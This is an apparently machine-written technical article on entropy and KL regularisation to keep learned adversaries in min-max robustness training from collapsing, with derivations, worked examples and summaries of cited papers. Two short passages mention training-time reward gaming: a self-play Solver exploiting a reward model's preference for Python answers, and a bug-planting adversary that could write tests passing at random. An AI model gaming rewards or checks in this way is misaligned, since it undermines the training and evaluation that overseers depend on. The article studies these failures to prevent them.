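# Entropy regularisation against collapse of the learned adversary in min-max training

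## The game between a model and a learned adversary, and how it collapses

Min-max training is a way of making a neural network (the model) robust, meaning reliable on difficult inputs. An adversary produces inputs on which the model has a high loss (the number that measures how far an output is from the correct one), training adjusts the model to lower its loss on them, and the adversary then produces high-loss inputs for the adjusted model. The adversary can be a fixed procedure or a second neural network that is also trained, called a learned adversary. Learned adversaries tend to collapse, which means that nearly all of their output becomes a few inputs or one style of input, and the model has little left to learn from. Entropy regularisation counters collapse by adding a term to the adversary's objective that grows as the adversary spreads its probability over more inputs.

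### Computed and learned adversaries

Much of the method grew up around image classifiers. A classifier takes a list of pixel values $x$ and returns a label, which training compares with the correct label $y$. Write $\theta$ for the model's parameters and $L(\theta, x, y)$ for its loss. The gradient of the loss with respect to $x$ gives, for every pixel, the direction in which a small change raises the loss. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, moved every pixel by the same small amount $\epsilon$ in that direction:

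$$\eta = \epsilon \, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)).$$

The fast gradient sign method needs one gradient computation per image. When a handwritten-digit classifier was trained on equally weighted clean and perturbed images, with the perturbations recomputed against the current model throughout, its error rate on perturbed digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%.

Huang, Xu and colleagues (2015), in *Learning with a Strong Adversary*, wrote the procedure as an explicit min-max problem. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave it this form:

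$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right].$$

$D$ is the distribution of real images and their labels, and $S$ is the set of permitted perturbations, such as those that change no pixel by more than $\epsilon$. The inner maximisation, inside the brackets, finds the permitted version of each image that gives the current model the highest loss. The outer minimisation changes $\theta$ to reduce that loss. In practice, each training step finds an approximately worst perturbation $\delta$, holds it fixed, and updates the model on $x+\delta$ as in ordinary training. Huang and colleagues proved that, under fairly mild smoothness conditions, the gradient at an exact worst perturbation is the correct one for the whole problem. Training on real networks only approximates the inner maximum, so the proof supports this method but does not guarantee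 that its gradient is correct.

Mądry and colleagues solved the inner problem by projected gradient descent, which repeats the small sign step and moves the image back inside $S$ after each one. They started from a random point each time and took 40 steps per image for digits and 7 for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. They also ran the attack from 100,000 random starts around each of five images. The final losses were nearly equal, but the perturbed images lay about as far apart as random points in $S$ would. The random start therefore gives this adversary variety with almost no loss of difficulty. The adversary also has no parameters that could carry a bias towards certain perturbations from one image to the next.

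A learned adversary does have such parameters. Call them $\phi$, and let $p_\phi$ be the distribution of inputs that the network produces. The objective becomes

$$\min_\theta \max_\phi \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim p_\phi}[L(\theta, x, y)].$$

One reason to train a second network as the adversary is speed. *Learning to Defense by Learning to Attack* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2018) reports the time taken for one pass over the CIFAR-10 training images. Ordinary training took 106.5 seconds, training against a ten-step gradient attack took 1310.8, and training against a network that turns an image and its gradient into a perturbation took 617.5. The saving can be even larger relative to a big model. The attack networks in *Adversarial Transformation Networks* (2017) trained in hours, while the classifier they attacked had taken weeks.

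Gradient steps also need inputs that can change by small amounts. A pixel's brightness can change by a hundredth, but there is no intermediate step between two words, or between a wall and a gap in a maze. A network that generates whole sentences or mazes avoids this problem. Its search can also improve during training. Jiang and colleagues point out that a single network perturbs all the images, so it can learn structure that successful perturbations share, whereas a gradient attack starts from scratch on each image.

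None of this helps if the network misses too much of what a stronger attack would find. Jiang and colleagues also tried a simpler attacker that sees only the image, not the gradient. It was the fastest, at 293.7 seconds, but the model trained against it correctly classified only 0.01% of images under a 20-step gradient attack, compared with 94.53% of clean images.

### The difference from a generative adversarial network

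A generative adversarial network (GAN) also trains two networks with opposed objectives. A generator turns random noise into images, such as pictures of faces. A discriminator is trained to distinguish these from real photographs, while the generator is trained to produce pictures that the discriminator classifies as real. The real photographs therefore help determine the game's solution, at which the generated pictures have the same distribution as the photographs. A generator that omits half the kinds of face has not reached that solution.

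In min-max training the model does its ordinary task, such as labelling images or answering questions, and the adversary's reward is the model's loss. *Adversarial Example Games* (Bose, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) notes that the game between its generator and classifier involves only classifying the generated dataset, not comparing it with a real one. Nothing in the objective keeps the inputs realistic. For perturbed images, a constraint outside the objective, the set $S$, keeps them realistic, since a photograph of a cat with imperceptible changes is still a photograph of a cat. An adversary that writes its inputs from scratch has no original to stay close to, so the designer has to tie its inputs to real ones in some other way.

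### Entropy, divergence and learning from samples

Entropy measures how widely a probability distribution $p$ spreads:

$$H(p) = -\sum_x p(x) \log p(x).$$

Entropy is zero when one input has all the probability and greatest when all inputs are equally likely. With natural logarithms and four possible inputs, equal probabilities give an entropy of about 1.39, and probabilities of 97%, 1%, 1% and 1% give about 0.17. Bose and colleagues also use entropy in a different sense. When they place no limit on the classifier, the best generator in their game maximises the entropy of the label given the image. This measures how ambiguous the images are, so a generator could score well on it with very little variety.

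The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence compares $p$ with a second distribution $q$:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_x p(x) \log \frac{p(x)}{q(x)}.$$

The KL divergence of $p$ from $q$ is zero when the two agree and grows as $p$ puts probability where $q$ has little. In min-max training, $q$ is usually a reference distribution of plausible inputs, and a KL penalty subtracts a multiple of the divergence from the adversary's objective. Suppose $q$ gives 33% to each of three well-formed questions and 1% to a string of gibberish. An adversary that always outputs the same well-formed question has a divergence of about 1.1, and one that always outputs the gibberish has a divergence of about 4.6. Both have zero entropy, because entropy, unlike the divergence, does not depend on which inputs get the probability. Equal shares on all four strings give the highest possible entropy and a divergence of about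 0.6, because a quarter of the output is gibberish.

How the adversary's network learns depends on what it outputs. With images, the gradient of the loss can run back through the model and the image into the adversary's parameters, and *Machine vs Machine* (2017) describes an attack network that learns this way. Text breaks the chain, because the adversary draws each word at random from a finite vocabulary. Policy-gradient learning, a standard tool of reinforcement learning, gets round the break. The adversary draws a batch of inputs, the model's failures give each input a score $R(x)$, and an update makes inputs that scored above a baseline $b$ (often the batch average) more probable and the others less so:

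$$\nabla_\phi \, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_\phi}[R(x)] = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_\phi}\left[(R(x) - b)\, \nabla_\phi \log p_\phi(x)\right].$$

*Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (Kuba, Gu and colleagues, 2025) uses this scheme with one language model in two roles. The model writes a batch of queries as Challenger and several answers to each query as Solver. A query scores well if the Solver's average reward on it falls below the average for the batch.

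The adversary gets scores only for the inputs it draws. Suppose it picks from a finite list, and a softmax function turns an adjustable number $z_i$ for each input into a probability $p_i$. The expected gradient for $z_i$ is then $p_i(R_i - \bar{R})$, where $R_i$ is the score for input $i$ and $\bar{R}$ is the adversary's average score. Because this gradient is scaled by $p_i$, a rare input gains probability slowly, however hard the model would find it.

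### Four failures

An invented example illustrates all four. A network writes arithmetic questions with their answers, a language model tries to solve them, and the network's score is the share the model gets wrong. At the start, the model gets 90% of percentage questions, 88% of date questions and 88% of unit conversions wrong.

The objective favours an adversary that concentrates on a few inputs. For a fixed model, the expected loss is an average over inputs, so it is highest when the adversary picks only those with the largest loss. An adversary that spreads evenly over the three kinds of question scores 88.7%, and one that asks only about percentages scores 90%. The second gains 1.3 points but no longer tests two of the model's three weaknesses. The model then gets no training signal on dates and unit conversions, and it may fit the quirks of the percentage questions without learning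 percentages.

Narrow training data cause this kind of damage whatever their source. Mądry and colleagues found that, at large perturbation sizes, the one-step attack produces such a limited set of examples that the classifier overfits to them. The classifier then did badly on natural images and showed no robustness to the multi-step attack. *NAG* (2017), which trains a generator as the attacker, added a diversity term because a generator rewarded only for fooling the classifier might settle on a limited set of perturbations.

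Measuring the difficulty of an adversary's questions is not enough to reveal collapse. In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained one language model both to plant bugs in real software and to repair them. They describe a "tunnel-vision" challenger that sets only long multiplications and lengthens the numbers whenever the solver improves, which keeps the questions at exactly the difficulty the reward favours. This is a theoretical argument, but their experiments showed a milder form of the problem. When given a plain instruction to introduce bugs, the model mostly planted trivial one-line changes, and the solver learned least from those.

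If the model does learn the concentrated inputs, exhaustion comes next. Suppose its error on percentages falls to 2%, while 99.8% of the adversary's questions are still about percentages and 0.1% each are about dates and units. Questions about dates would now score 88%, so the adversary would score higher by switching to them, but only about one in eight batches of 64 questions contains anything other than percentages. If every question in a batch scores the same, every score equals the baseline and the update is zero. By the softmax formula, the expected push towards dates is roughly a hundred times weaker than it would be if the questions were spread evenly.

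The model keeps practising what it can already do, so its loss stays near zero and it gets hardly any gradient to learn from. On the training curves, this looks like success. *SPADE* (2026) reports that R-Zero, a scheme in which one copy of a language model sets problems for another, stops improving after a few iterations. Practising problems the model has already mastered would produce such a plateau, but so would several other things.

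An adversary that does change its attacks can still cycle between old ones. Suppose that after a round of percentage questions, the model fails 5% of percentage questions and 80% of date questions. The adversary switches to dates, the model learns dates but loses its skill at percentages, and the adversary switches back. The adversary's success rate looks healthy because it is always finding real failures, but the model keeps relearning the same two skills and ends up with whichever came last. Training on a mixture of both kinds of question would have taught it both. More generally, Bose and colleagues say of their own game that, except in special cases, one cannot expect an equilibrium when the generator is deterministic, meaning that it always gives the same image the same perturbation.

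Errors in the inner maximisation can also cause cycling. Jiang and colleagues show that the training step at an approximately worst input can point against the step at the true worst input, and that training may then cycle without converging. An obvious way to check for cycling is to keep old attacks and test the model against them. *Machine vs Machine* did this with gradient attacks from successive rounds, and recorded each defence's worst result and its result against the current attack.

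In the remaining failure, the adversary wins with invalid examples, which raise the loss without exposing an error. The model nearly always fails the unanswerable question "Tom gives away three of his apples; how many are left?", whose official answer is given as 5, and training on it teaches the model to invent a number. Invalid examples also make the other failures worse. Because the model cannot learn to answer them, they stay useful to the adversary, whereas a valid weakness loses its value once the model has repaired it.

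Image attacks already carry this risk. Goodfellow and colleagues observe that adversarial training copies each label from a nearby clean image, which is safe only while the change to the image is small. Mądry and colleagues note that an adversary free to change every pixel by more than half its range can turn any picture a uniform grey, which no classifier could label. Text has no such distance to limit, and Kuba and colleagues rely on a KL penalty to stop the Challenger from producing meaningless adversarial strings. Some of their runs still degenerated into what they call "adversarial nonsense", although their example concerns the Solver, which had found that a reward model favoured answers in Python and gave such answers to most queries. They added a quality score to both players' rewards, so the players were no longer strictly opposed.

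An entropy term does not stop the adversary from asking unanswerable questions, since a million differently worded ones have very high entropy. Validity checks help only partly. In the system of Wei and colleagues, the bug-planting role scores −1 if its bug fails a set of automatic consistency checks and −0.8 if the solver's attempts all succeed or all fail. Between those extremes, the score rises as fewer attempts succeed, and with eight attempts per bug the best target is a success rate of about 20%. This rules out plainly unsolvable bugs but, as Wei and colleagues point out, not a test that passes at random one time in five whatever the solver writes. They know of no clean way to forbid this when the adversary can write arbitrary programs. They suggest grounding the adversary in large and varied real data and keeping it close to its behaviour before training.

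## What an entropy term changes: derivation and worked examples

Hold the model fixed and suppose that the adversary chooses among $N$ inputs. Input $i$ causes a loss $L_i$, and the adversary outputs it with probability $p_i$, so the adversary's objective is the expected loss

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i L_i .$$

This objective is linear in the probabilities. Moving 1% of the probability from an input with loss 0.1 to an input with loss 2.0 raises the objective by 0.019, and moving the next 1% raises it by the same amount. Because the gain never shrinks, the objective keeps rising until the input with the highest loss has all the probability. When several inputs tie for the highest loss, any mixture of them is optimal, including one that puts all the probability on a single input.

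Dong, Deng and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Distributional Training for Robust Deep Learning*, met this problem when they trained image classifiers against a whole distribution of perturbations around each picture. Without a further term, the best distribution shrinks to a point and the method turns back into ordinary adversarial training. They therefore added the entropy of the distribution, weighted by a coefficient $\lambda$:

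$$J(p) = \sum_i p_i L_i + \lambda H(p).$$

### The exponential form

The best distribution for this objective has an exact formula. Define

$$p^*_i = \frac{\exp(L_i/\lambda)}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_{j=1}^{N} \exp(L_j/\lambda).$$

Taking logarithms gives $L_i = \lambda \log p^*_i + \lambda \log Z$. Putting this into $J$ and collecting terms gives

$$J(p) = \lambda \log Z - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p^*).$$

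The first term does not depend on $p$. The divergence in the second is never negative and is zero only when $p$ equals $p^*$. So $p^*$ is the only maximiser, and the adversary's maximum value is $\lambda \log Z$.

The formula makes the ratio of two inputs' probabilities $\exp((L_1 - L_2)/\lambda)$, so the input with the higher loss is more probable by a factor of about 2.7 for every $\lambda$ of difference between their losses. Three inputs with losses 2.0, 1.9 and 0.1 illustrate the effect of $\lambda$.

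| $\lambda$ | Probability of loss 2.0 | Probability of loss 1.9 | Probability of loss 0.1 | Expected loss | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2.00 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.00 | 1.97 | 0.58 |
| 1 | 0.49 | 0.44 | 0.07 | 1.82 | 0.90 |

At $\lambda = 0.1$ the adversary achieves an expected loss 0.03 below the maximum, but it also covers the second weakness, which is nearly as bad as the first. At $\lambda = 1$ it samples the two weaknesses almost equally often, but 7% of its output goes to an input that the model already handles.

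Policy-gradient training without the entropy term has no such resting point. The forum post *Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation* points out that many of these methods can keep raising an output's adjustable number $z$ in response to the same kind of reward, so a small difference in reward can produce an arbitrarily large difference in $z$. With the entropy term at $\lambda = 0.1$, a difference of 0.1 in loss produces a final difference of exactly 1 in $z$.

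### How far the result lies from the true maximum

Every term of $Z$ is positive, and none exceeds $\exp(L_{\max}/\lambda)$, where $L_{\max}$ is the highest loss. $Z$ therefore lies between that term and $N$ times that term, and taking logarithms gives

$$L_{\max} \;\le\; \lambda \log Z \;\le\; L_{\max} + \lambda \log N .$$

The regularised value exceeds the true maximum, $L_{\max}$, by at most $\lambda \log N$. For the three inputs above, the value is 2.03 at $\lambda = 0.1$, where the upper bound is 2.11, and 2.72 at $\lambda = 1$, where the upper bound is 3.10. The adversary's expected loss under $p^*$ is also at most $\lambda \log N$ below $L_{\max}$, because it equals the value minus $\lambda H(p^*)$, the value is at least $L_{\max}$, and entropy cannot exceed $\log N$.

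If training finds the parameters that minimise the regularised value, their true worst-case loss is at most $\lambda \log N$ above the lowest that any parameters could achieve.

This bound is small for a short list of inputs but much larger for text. A prompt of 20 words from a vocabulary of 50,000 is one of $50{,}000^{20}$ possible prompts, and the logarithm of that number is about 216. At $\lambda = 0.1$ the bound then allows an error of about 22, which is too large to be useful if losses are in single digits. The actual error can be large too. Suppose one prompt has a loss of 10 and a million others have a loss of zero. At $\lambda = 1$ the hard prompt gets only about 2% of the probability, because a million inputs at weight 1 outweigh a single input at weight 22,026. A coefficient that works for three inputs can make the entropy term outweigh the loss when there are millions, and counting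 near-identical rewordings as separate inputs makes this worse.

Pixel values vary continuously, so for perturbed images an integral replaces the sum in $Z$. The entropy of a narrow continuous distribution can be negative, and the bounds above no longer apply as they stand. The exponential form still holds if the integral is finite. *Adversarially Robust Learning via Entropic Regularization* (Jagatap, Joshi and colleagues, 2020) ensures that it is finite by giving zero probability to any input whose loss exceeds a fixed cap.

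### An invalid input, and a reference distribution

If we add an unanswerable question with a loss of 5 to the three inputs in the table, it takes about 91% of the probability at $\lambda = 1$. Raising $\lambda$ is a poor remedy. The unanswerable question still has 52% at $\lambda = 3$, and no value brings it below 25%, because entropy can at most equalise the four shares. Long before that point, the adversary also stops distinguishing the model's real weaknesses from the input with loss 0.1.

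A KL penalty deals with this better. Let $q$ be a reference distribution that gives 0.001 to the invalid question and 0.333 to each of the others, and let the adversary maximise

$$\sum_i p_i L_i - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q).$$

The same algebra as before gives

$$p_i = \frac{q_i \exp(L_i/\lambda)}{\sum_j q_j \exp(L_j/\lambda)} .$$

At $\lambda = 1$ the invalid question's share falls to about 3%. The valid inputs get roughly 47%, 43% and 7%, and their proportions to one another stay the same because the reference gives them equal weight.

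An entropy bonus is the special case in which $q$ is uniform. If every $q_i$ equals $1/N$, then $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \log N - H(p)$, so penalising the KL divergence is the same as rewarding entropy, up to a constant. An entropy term therefore pulls the adversary towards a uniform distribution over everything it can output. This is harmless when the adversary chooses a perturbation within a small permitted set, but when it is a network that writes text one word at a time, almost all the text drawn from a uniform distribution is gibberish. The formula also covers hard limits such as the permitted set $S$, because if $q$ is zero outside $S$, the adversary can't choose anything there, however high the loss.

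A small but positive reference probability offers no such guarantee, because a large enough loss can outweigh the penalty. At $\lambda = 1$, the invalid question would take half the probability if its loss rose from 5 to about 8.5. With the loss left at 5, it takes 40% at $\lambda = 0.5$ and almost all of it at $\lambda = 0.1$. Lowering $\lambda$ to concentrate a KL-penalised adversary on the hardest inputs therefore also weakens the penalty for choosing implausible ones.

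Combining the two terms has a less obvious effect. With weight $\alpha$ on entropy and $\beta$ on the KL penalty, the solution becomes

$$p_i \propto q_i^{\beta/(\alpha+\beta)} \exp\!\left(\frac{L_i}{\alpha+\beta}\right).$$

The exponent on $q_i$ is now below 1, which flattens the reference. If both weights are 0.5, they still sum to 1, but the invalid question gets about 35% instead of 3%. An entropy bonus added for variety partly cancels the KL penalty's effect of keeping the distribution close to the reference, unless the designer raises the penalty's weight to compensate.

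Jagatap and colleagues assume an exponential distribution of adversarial images at the outset. Theirs gives a perturbed image $x'$ a probability proportional to

$$\exp\!\left(L(x') - \frac{\gamma}{2}\|x'-x\|^2\right),$$

where $x$ is the original image and $\gamma$ sets the cost of moving away from it. Apart from the cap on the loss, this is the solution for $\lambda = 1$ with a bell-shaped reference distribution centred on the original image, and a larger $\gamma$ makes the bell narrower. No second network is necessary to sample from it. Jagatap and colleagues repeatedly take a gradient step that raises the loss, pull the image back towards the original, and add random noise, a procedure called Langevin dynamics. The projected gradient attack differs in that its randomness comes only from the starting point.

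### A gradient for the model, and an end to cycling

The entropy term also changes the model's minimisation problem. Without it, the model minimises the highest loss over the inputs, which has a kink wherever two inputs tie for the highest loss. Crossing the kink switches the gradient from that of one input's loss to that of the other's. At the tie there is no single gradient, so the model's next step depends on which of the two inputs the adversary happens to output.

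With the entropy term, there is one best distribution for each setting of the model's parameters $\theta$, and it changes smoothly as they change. The gradient of the regularised value is

$$\nabla_\theta \left(\lambda \log Z\right) = \sum_i p^*_i \,\nabla_\theta L_i .$$

We can therefore sample inputs from $p^*$, hold them fixed and train the model on them as usual. Because $p^*$ already maximises the adversary's objective, small changes to it have no first-order effect on that objective, and its dependence on $\theta$ adds nothing to the gradient. Dong and colleagues prove a corresponding result for distributions of image perturbations.

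A game with two attacks shows how the entropy term affects cycling. The model puts a share $w$ of its effort into defending against attack A and the remaining $1-w$ into defending against attack B. Its loss is $1-w$ under attack A and $w$ under attack B, so its worst-case loss is smallest at $w = 1/2$. After each reply from the adversary, the model takes a gradient step of size $\eta$.

Suppose $\eta = 0.1$, there is no entropy term, and $w$ starts at 0.46. Attack A has the higher loss, so the adversary uses only A and the model moves $w$ to 0.56. Attack B now has the higher loss, so the adversary switches to B and the model moves $w$ back to 0.46. This cycle repeats for as long as training lasts.

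The entropy-regularised adversary uses both attacks, with probabilities given by the exponential form. The model's step becomes

$$w \leftarrow w + \eta\,(p_A - p_B) = w - \eta \tanh\!\left(\frac{w - 1/2}{\lambda}\right).$$

For small $x$, $\tanh x$ is close to $x$, so near the solution each step multiplies the distance from $1/2$ by $1 - \eta/\lambda$. The distance shrinks if that factor lies between −1 and 1, which requires $\lambda > \eta/2$. With $\lambda = 0.2$, each step halves the distance, so the model goes from 0.46 to 0.48 and then to 0.49. With $\lambda = 0.04$, just below the threshold of 0.05, the model ends up alternating indefinitely between about 0.464 and 0.536.

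The threshold is specific to this example, in which the adversary responds instantly and exactly, as a trained network does not. A smaller step size would also narrow the swing without any entropy term, but it would slow learning. The mechanism does carry over. When two losses differ by a tiny amount, an unregularised adversary switches attacks completely, whereas a regularised one only slightly changes the proportions in which it mixes them.

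Entropy regularisation introduces a bias that doesn't appear in the symmetric example, where the regularised and worst-case solutions coincide. If attack B instead does twice the damage, with a loss of $2w$, the worst-case solution is $w = 1/3$, where both losses are 0.667. At $\lambda = 0.1$ the regularised game settles at $w = 0.310$, with losses of 0.690 under A and 0.620 under B. The loss under A is slightly above the worst-case optimum, but by less than the bound of $\lambda \log N = 0.069$. Lowering $\lambda$ during training removes this bias, but with a fixed step size the oscillation returns once $\lambda$ drops below the threshold.

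### How a sampling adversary loses entropy

So far the adversary has always reached its best distribution. A network that learns by policy gradient only moves towards it, on the evidence of the inputs it draws. The entropy term then acts as an addition to each input's score:

$$R(x) \;\longrightarrow\; R(x) - \lambda \log p_\phi(x).$$

The addition is larger for rarer inputs. Reinforcement learning has long used this device. *Understanding the impact of entropy on policy optimization* (2018) describes a version that adds the entropy of the choice at each step to that step's reward, to keep the learner from settling too early on one fixed behaviour.

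The entropy term is much better at preventing collapse than at reversing it. In the earlier arithmetic example, the model starts with error rates of 90% on percentages and 88% each on dates and units. At $\lambda = 0.1$, the adversary's best distribution is 38% percentages, 31% dates and 31% units. Suppose instead that training starts without the term, the adversary collapses to 99.8% percentages, and the model then learns percentages. Adding the term at that point raises the effective score of a date question from 0.88 to about 1.57, but the expected push towards dates less than doubles, because it is still proportional to the 0.1% probability of asking about them.

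An adversary can lose entropy even when it has no reason to prefer one input. Suppose it chooses between two questions with equal probability and the model fails each of them half the time. The adversary draws one question per update, with a baseline of 0.5 and a learning rate of 0.4. If it draws the first question and the model fails, that question's probability rises to 55%. If the model passes, the probability falls to 45%. The expected change in probability is zero, but either outcome lowers the entropy, because entropy is highest when the two probabilities are equal.

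Later updates can restore the balance, but they become weaker as the adversary becomes more lopsided. The first update changes the gap between the adjustable numbers $z_1$ and $z_2$ by 0.2. Once the first question has 99% of the probability, drawing it changes the gap by only 0.004. Only drawing the other question changes the gap by much, and that happens about once in a hundred draws. So the adversary drifts away from equal shares by chance, then stays concentrated on one question for long stretches. *An Alternate Policy Gradient Estimator for Softmax Policies* (2021) shows the extreme case in a choice among three options with noisy rewards. When one option has all the probability, the usual gradient estimates have no variance, so noise cannot move the learner off that option, even if it is the wrong one.

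### The covariance account

When scores do differ, entropy changes systematically. In *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained 11 base language models, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, to solve mathematics and programming problems by trial and reward. They used neither an entropy term nor a KL penalty to a reference model, and entropy dropped towards zero in every run. On average, 73% of the fall came in the first 200 of 2,400 gradient steps, and 94% in the first 800.

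Their explanation starts from the softmax function. If an update changes each adjustable number $z_i$ by a small amount $\Delta z_i$, the entropy changes by approximately

$$\Delta H \approx -\sum_i p_i\left(\log p_i - \overline{\log p}\right)\Delta z_i = -\mathrm{Cov}(\log p_i,\, \Delta z_i),$$

where the bar denotes the average under $p$. An update that mainly raises outputs which were already likely has a positive covariance and lowers the entropy.

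The size of $\Delta z_i$ depends on the learning method. Let the advantage $A_i$ be the amount by which an output's score exceeds the average. Under the plain policy gradient, $\Delta z_i = \eta\, p_i A_i$, which gives

$$\Delta H \approx -\eta\,\mathrm{Cov}(\log p_i,\; p_i A_i).$$

The simpler formula $-\eta\,\mathrm{Cov}(\log p_i, A_i)$, with the advantage alone, holds for the natural policy gradient, a variant that removes the factor $p_i$ from the update. Roughly, under both formulas, entropy falls when likely outputs score well or unlikely outputs score badly, and rises in the opposite cases.

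Suppose an adversary outputs three inputs with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and their scores are 2.0, 1.9 and 0.1. The most likely input also has the highest score, and a plain policy-gradient step lowers the entropy by about $0.064\,\eta$. If the scores are reversed, so that the most likely input scores 0.1 and the least likely scores 2.0, the same step raises the entropy by about $0.114\,\eta$.

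*CE-GPPO* (2025) lists the three assumptions behind the formulas: a separate adjustable number for every output in every context, steps small enough for a linear approximation, and advantages that average to zero. The first fails for any real network, where changing one weight changes the probabilities of many outputs. *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which derives the same kind of result, notes that the corresponding expression is much more complicated for a transformer, the network design behind current language models. *Cyclical Entropy Eruption* (2026) shows that, for any network, the rate at which entropy changes equals minus the covariance between each output's log-probability and the rate at which that log-probability changes. The assumptions are needed only to predict the log-probability changes from the advantages.

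To test that prediction, Cui and colleagues trained the language model Qwen2.5-7B and recorded both sides of the formula at each step. They claim an exact match in their abstract, but the comparison they report shows two curves of similar shape, which both start high, then fall and level off. The covariance stayed positive throughout, consistent with the steady loss of entropy. It was larger on easy problems than on hard ones, presumably because a model's most likely answer to an easy problem is usually right.

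Their interventions, which target the few tokens with the largest covariance, are stronger evidence. At the first training step, the covariance averaged 0.003 over all tokens (the words or word fragments that a language model outputs one at a time) but 5.65 over the top 0.02%. Penalising changes to the top 0.2% of tokens in the 7-billion-parameter model, or the top 0.02% in the 32-billion one, kept entropy more than ten times as high as its plateau in ordinary training. Average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks rose from 38.6% to 40.6% for the smaller model and from 45.8% to 52.2% for the larger.

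A plain entropy term did less well in the same setting. Coefficients of 0.0001 and 0.001 hardly affected entropy, and 0.01 made it explode. A coefficient of 0.005 held entropy steady but gave no better accuracy than other methods. This narrow usable range is one reason to adjust $\lambda$ automatically.

Details of the update rule can raise or lower entropy independently of any difference in scores. Many training methods limit how far a token's probability can move in response to one batch, often to between 0.8 and 1.2 times its old value. The upper limit binds only on unlikely tokens. A token at 1% can rise no higher than 1.2%, while one at 90% can rise to 100% without reaching its limit. The upper limit therefore holds back the updates that would raise entropy, which are those where a rare token scores well. In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025),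 Jin, Gao and colleagues raised the upper limit from 1.2 to 1.28, and entropy increased instead of collapsing. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that removing the upper limit altogether also raises entropy, while removing the lower limit reduces it.

These results come from models that answer questions, and two differences matter when the learner is an adversary. The first is that low entropy does more harm to an adversary. A model can give the same correct answer to a question every time without lowering its benchmark score. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) found that a 7-billion-parameter model trained with one method, GTPO, still had 71.0% accuracy on a standard set of mathematics problems, although its entropy fell almost to zero early in training. Ranking the compared methods by entropy did not give the same order as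 ranking them by accuracy. An adversary that always outputs the same question, however good the question, leaves the model's other weaknesses untested.

Scores in the answering task are also fixed, since a correct answer remains correct, whereas an adversary's scores change as the model it attacks learns. If the adversary mostly asks about percentages and the model learns percentages, the adversary's most likely questions become its worst-scoring ones. The covariance then turns negative, and the formula predicts that entropy will rise. This reversal doesn't happen when the model never changes, so the covariance account predicts that collapse will be most persistent in that case.

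### Three quantities called entropy

Most adversaries start from a context $c$, such as a photograph to perturb or a topic to write about, and have a separate distribution $p(x \mid c)$ for each one. The entropy for one context is that of $p(x \mid c)$, and the entropy over all contexts is that of the pooled output, $\bar p(x) = \sum_c P(c)\,p(x \mid c)$, where $P(c)$ is how often each context occurs. The pooled entropy is always at least the average of the single-context entropies and can be far above it.

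Consider an adversary that receives one of four topics with equal probability. If it has exactly one question for each topic, its entropy for any one topic is zero, but its pooled entropy is 1.39 because the topics vary. If it ignores the topic and picks uniformly at random from the same four questions, both entropies are 1.39, although the pooled output is no more varied than before. A regulariser on pooled entropy can therefore leave the adversary repeating one question within each topic, while a regulariser on per-topic entropy can leave it repeating the same questions across topics. The entropy term of Dong and colleagues applies to each input separately, like per-topic entropy. It spreads the perturbations of each photograph but does not directly reward differences between the perturbations of different photographs.

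For language models, the usual measure is the entropy of the next token given its context, averaged over contexts. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) takes the context to be the question and all the tokens so far, and averages over positions and a set of questions. This does not measure the entropy of outputs pooled across contexts, although the names "global entropy" and "policy entropy" suggest that it does. A low value per token also doesn't always mean that the texts are alike, because the entropy of a whole text is the sum over its tokens. At 0.05 nats per token, a 100-token text has an entropy of 5 nats, as much as an even choice among about 150 texts.

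The third quantity belongs to the model and not to the adversary. A classifier gives each image a probability for every label, and the entropy of those probabilities measures how unsure the classifier is about that image. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Maximum-Entropy Adversarial Data Augmentation for Improved Generalization and Robustness*, maximise this quantity. Starting from a training image $x_0$ with label $y$, they take gradient steps towards the image $x$ that maximises

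$$L(\theta, x, y) + \beta\, h(\theta, x) - \gamma\, c_\theta(x, x_0),$$

where $h$ is the entropy of the classifier's predictions on $x$ and $c_\theta$ is the squared distance between the classifier's internal representations of the two images. They add the resulting images to the training data. Their adversary has no distribution of its own for each image, only a computed result, and nothing in the objective rewards it for producing several different ones.

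The pictures don't have to vary for $h$ to be high, as with the label entropy in the game of Bose and colleagues. Only the distance penalty keeps the search from ending at the same ambiguous picture every time. The entropy term also shifts the search away from confident errors. In a problem with two labels, a classifier that gives the correct label a probability of 1% has a loss of 4.6 and a prediction entropy of 0.06, while one that gives it 50% has a loss of 0.69 and an entropy of 0.69.

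Zhao and colleagues want images that carry a great deal of information into the classifier's internal representation. They show that the entropy of the predicted labels, pooled over the whole dataset, is a lower bound on that information when each image has one definite prediction. For the computation, they replace this pooled entropy with the average of the entropies for single images, so the method raises uncertainty about individual images. The average is never larger than the pooled entropy, and it can be zero when the pooled entropy is at its maximum. For example, a classifier that is certain about every image and uses ten labels equally often has a pooled entropy of 2.30 and an average of zero.

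## Hard negative examples for word and knowledge-graph embeddings

The formulas for an adversary that chooses from a finite list almost exactly fit an early system from *Adversarial Contrastive Estimation* (Bose, Ling and Cao, 2018). *Adversarial Contrastive Estimation* trained one network to pick wrong answers and a second network, the model, to tell them from right ones. The model learns embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent words or other items so that related items have related numbers.

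### Why random negatives become too easy

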